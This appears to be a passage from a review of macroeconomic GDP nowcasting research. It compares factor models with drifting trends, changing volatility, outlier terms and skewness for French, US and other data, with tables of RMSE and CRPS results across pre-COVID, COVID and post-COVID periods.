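The two Federal Reserve banks had disagreed even more a month earlier. On 28 March the New York Fed's nowcast was 2.86% and GDPNow's was −2.8%, according to investingLive's *NY Fed GDP tracker paints a different picture* (2025). Companies were importing goods ahead of new tariffs, and investors were importing gold. GDPNow subtracts imports when it adds up the components of GDP, so the surge in imports lowered its nowcast sharply. Gold held as an investment does not count in GDP, so the Atlanta Fed introduced a gold-adjusted version on 6 March, which it describes in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025). In a factor model, imports are one series among many, and they usually rise when the economy is growing.

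Modeling the components of GDP might correct this kind of error, which drifting volatility cannot. The *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model* (2025), a New York Fed staff report, forecasts the components jointly from common factors and makes them add up to total GDP. On average over a long historical sample, it improved on a standard factor model by 15% in RMSE and 20% in log score. The adding-up requirement is an accounting rule that always holds, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it from a few crises.

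### French GDP before, during and after the pandemic

*Nowcasting Economic Activity with Fat Tails and Outliers* (Hong, 2023) has the most detailed comparison by period. It starts from a basic factor model of French GDP with 27 series, 11 of them surveys, and adds a drifting trend and changing volatility, then several kinds of outlier terms. The pseudo real-time test starts in 2005 and uses data going back to 1980.

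Hong's outlier terms multiply the typical size of a series' own shock for one month. The t version draws the multiplier from a distribution related to Student's t. The uniform version sets it to 1 in most months and otherwise picks a number between 2 and 10, all equally likely. A hybrid uses both. By Hong's count, an average monthly French series had 14 moderate and 0.6 large outliers before the pandemic. The t version generates about 11 moderate outliers and almost no large ones, the uniform version about one moderate and three large, and the hybrid about nine moderate and 0.4 large.

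Before the pandemic, trend and volatility alone reduced the RMSE by 12 to 13% in each month of the current quarter. Adding uniform outlier terms changed that reduction by less than half a percentage point. With t outliers the reduction was only 6 to 12%, and in the first month the hybrid was no better than the basic model.

*How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?* (Hong, 2026) separates the pandemic from the quarters before and after it. The table pools the three monthly nowcasts of each quarter and divides each model's score by the basic model's, so a figure below 1 means the richer model did better. All four models include the trend and changing volatility.

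| Measure and outlier terms | Before COVID | COVID | After COVID | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, none | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| RMSE, t | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| RMSE, uniform | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| RMSE, hybrid | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| CRPS, none | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
| CRPS, t | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| CRPS, uniform | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
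| CRPS, hybrid | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.64 |

The ranking depends on the period. Before COVID, the hybrid had the largest RMSE of the four richer models. During COVID, it was the only one with a smaller RMSE than the basic model, by 34%, and its CRPS was 54% lower. Afterwards, all four were worse than the basic model on both measures, but none of these differences is statistically significant, and they come from very few quarters because the test ends in September 2022.

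The last column mostly reflects the COVID column, because the pandemic accounts for roughly 95% of the basic model's total squared error and the 59 quarters before it for about 3%. A forecaster who saw only the whole-test RMSE would choose the hybrid over the model with trend and volatility but no outliers, although the hybrid had been less accurate for almost 15 years before the pandemic.

Hong argues that the hybrid succeeds because it keeps the pandemic from distorting the model's estimates from earlier data. Adding the first wave to the sample changed the estimated pre-pandemic volatility of GDP's own shocks by 9% in the hybrid, 47% in the model without outliers and 75% in the uniform version. But for industrial production, the hybrid's estimates shifted by 34%, slightly more than the basic model's 31%.

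Hong also tried the simplest treatment of outliers, deleting observations more than five interquartile ranges from the median. This changed almost nothing before COVID. With the pandemic included, it doubled the basic model's RMSE in the last month of the quarter because it removed the observations that showed the collapse.

### How the French conclusions changed

The abstract of the 2024 version of the first paper reports that outlier models "consistently outperform" the benchmark and improve accuracy by 44% during major crises. Hong (2025), the working-paper edition, repeats both claims and calls the uniform version more robust than the t version. The 2026 presentation finds no clear winner between those two. It describes outlier terms as "crisis insurance" and reports that before COVID they had no clear advantage over a model with only the trend and changing volatility.

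The 44% figure is correct but very selective. It is the uniform version's reduction in RMSE relative to the basic model for nowcasts made in the last month of the quarter, over the whole test to 2022. In that month, the version with trend and volatility but no outliers reduced RMSE by 43%, so the outlier terms added one percentage point. For nowcasts made two months earlier, the uniform version's RMSE was twice the basic model's. When the three months are pooled, its RMSE is 48% higher than the basic model's, as shown in the whole-test column above.

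Comparing them with the basic model also made outlier terms look more useful than they were. Before COVID, the outlier models beat the basic model, but so did the version without outlier terms, by at least as much for point nowcasts. The data and models hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the conclusions changed because Hong separated the periods, pooled the monthly nowcasts and put more weight on the comparison with the version without outlier terms.

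It is fair to call the hybrid "insurance" if it is only slightly less accurate in normal times. Before COVID, its RMSE was 7% higher than that of the model without outliers. A central bank may accept that for a much smaller error in a pandemic. But the hybrid has shown this benefit in only one event, and Hong developed it after seeing that event.

### Changing volatility or fat tails

Changing volatility and fat-tailed shocks can both explain why GDP growth has more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict. If calm and turbulent periods alternate, the combined data will have fat tails even if the shocks within each period are normal. A forecaster who already models the changing volatility may therefore gain little from adding fat-tailed shocks.

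*Performance analysis of nowcasting of GDP growth when allowing for conditional heteroscedasticity* compares the two for Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It uses an autoregression instead of a factor model, so nothing else differs between the versions. The nowcast of growth g depends only on the previous quarter:

nowcastₜ = γ₀ + γ₁gₜ₋₁

In the simplest version, the shocks are normal and have constant variance. The others use t-distributed shocks, changing variance, or both. The changing variance follows

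σₜ² = ω + αεₜ₋₁² + βσₜ₋₁²

where ε is the error in the previous quarter. A large error therefore widens the next quarter's band, and calm quarters narrow it again. The study produced a nowcast for each of the 100 quarters from late 1994 to the third quarter of 2019.

Point accuracy hardly changed in any country. The richer versions were slightly worse for the United Kingdom and the United States, probably because of the extra parameters. Allowing volatility to change over time improved the density nowcasts for every country except France. Adding fat tails as well helped little, except for the United Kingdom and the United States, where the shocks still had fat tails after accounting for changing volatility.

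These results come from revised data and a model without monthly indicators. They isolate the effect of the error distribution well, but they leave out how volatility changes the weight of news in a factor model.

### Why the bands can improve without the central estimate

In the autoregression, the width of the band depends directly on σ. σ affects the nowcast itself only through γ₀ and γ₁, which change slightly because estimation gives turbulent quarters less weight.

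In a factor model, volatility also affects the Kalman gain K, but only through the ratio of the factor's forecast variance P to the series' noise variance R. In the example with industrial production, K is 0.27. If both variances double, K is still 0.27 and the nowcast responds to news as before, but the correct band becomes 41% wider. Higher volatility changes the nowcast only when P and R rise by different proportions.

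Even then, a somewhat wrong gain does little harm. If a forecaster uses a gain k instead of the best gain K, the variance of the error in the factor rises by

(k − K)² × (λ²P + R)

Because the difference is squared, small mistakes in the gain add little to the error variance. In the example, a gain that is 20% too high raises the error variance by about 5% and the RMSE by less than 3%. The GDP nowcast is affected even less, because much of its error comes from GDP's own shocks. By contrast, a 68% band that is 20% too narrow contains only about 57% of outcomes.

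This suggests the drifting trend produced most of the 12% gain in France before COVID. Hong reports that the basic model's nowcasts were too high after 2012, a bias that a trend can correct. The CRPS fell by 16%, but it falls with smaller errors as well as better bands. If every error and band had shrunk by 12%, the CRPS would have fallen by 12% too. That leaves a further improvement of about 5% for better-shaped bands, which fits the weak results for French volatility in the six-country study.

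Outlier terms did improve the French forecasts of extreme outcomes. At the end of each quarter, each model forecast the level that growth should fall below one time in 20, and Hong scored these forecasts, with lower scores being better. Before COVID, the score was 45% lower than the basic model's with trend and volatility, and 55% lower with t outliers. For the level that growth should exceed one time in 20, the reductions were 12% and 34%. With 59 quarters, though, only about three outcomes should lie beyond each level, so a few quarters strongly influenced these scores.

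### Uncertainty that leans to one side

A wider band around a nowcast is still symmetric. In April 2020 forecasters knew that US output had fallen but not by how much, yet a symmetric band around a nowcast close to zero gave a large boom the same probability as a deep slump. The model in *Asymmetric uncertainty*, by Paul Labonne, can give the two different probabilities because it has common factors for dispersion and skewness.

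Labonne tested this on US data vintages from February 2007 to April 2023, with about 13 monthly series. The table shows the CRPS of an autoregression and three factor models for quarterly growth.

| Period | Autoregression | Ordinary factor | + dispersion | + skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside both crises | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Q4 2007–Q2 2009 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Q1–Q3 2020 | 6.52 | 5.72 | 4.76 | 3.85 |

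Outside the crises, even the ordinary factor model did no better than an autoregression on past GDP growth. In the financial crisis its score was less than half the autoregression's (lower is better), and the additions made the score slightly worse. The additions clearly helped only in 2020. Three quarters from that year account for more than half of the ordinary model's total score, and the differences between the factor models were mostly not significant in tests over the whole period.

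In 2020, adding dispersion to the model with only the ordinary factor raised the log score from −10.1 to −6.0. Adding the skewness factor as well lowered it to −6.6, although it improved the CRPS. For first-quarter nowcasts made in April, however, only the factor model with skewness shifted probability towards a contraction early enough.

The added factors also made the bands more reliable, which average scores may not show. With the ordinary factor, too many outcomes fell near the middle of the forecast distribution, a sign that the bands were too wide. The dispersion factor largely corrected this. Bands that are too wide for calm quarters can be about right in a recession, which may be why the ordinary model scored so well in 2008 and 2009.

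### Why the US and French results differ

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found a much larger gain for the United States than Hong did for France. At the end of the quarter, their full model's RMSE was 25% below the basic model's, while Hong's t version gained 10% before COVID. In both countries, outlier terms barely changed the point nowcasts before 2020. Trend and volatility helped by about 8% in the United States and 13% in France.

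Most of the remaining difference comes from the lead-lag dynamics in the US model. Hong does not report the effect of lags separately. The New York Fed's results also suggest that these dynamics matter. In its rebuilt model, factors can depend on each other's past values, but each series responds only to the current factors. At the end of the quarter, the rebuilt model's RMSE against the third GDP estimate was only 2% below the old model's, whereas Antolin-Diaz and colleagues beat the old model by 11%. However, their test starts in 2000, six years before the bank's.

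The gains also depend on the benchmark. The additions had more to correct in the basic US model than in the New York Fed's old model, whose short estimation window made it harder to beat.

Differences in the indicators probably matter less. Both panels have just under 30 series, a little over a third of them surveys, and neither includes prices or financial variables. But the US test used the data vintages available at the time, while the French one used revised data. First releases contain errors that later revisions remove, so a model that discounts noisy observations may help more with them. The US test also begins earlier, so it includes the 2001 recession and more of the slowdown in trend growth.

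The economies also differ. In the six-country study, US growth had both changing volatility and fat tails, while French growth showed no clear sign of changing volatility. A feature that describes US data well may therefore be unnecessary in a French model.

Results also differ for the period after the pandemic. Extra factors improved nowcasts of Dutch GDP mostly after 2019, whereas every richer French model did worse than the basic one after COVID. The Dutch test added factors, which describe new common movements, and the French test added volatility terms, which reweight the existing ones. The Dutch gains also include the pandemic quarters, which Hong counts separately.
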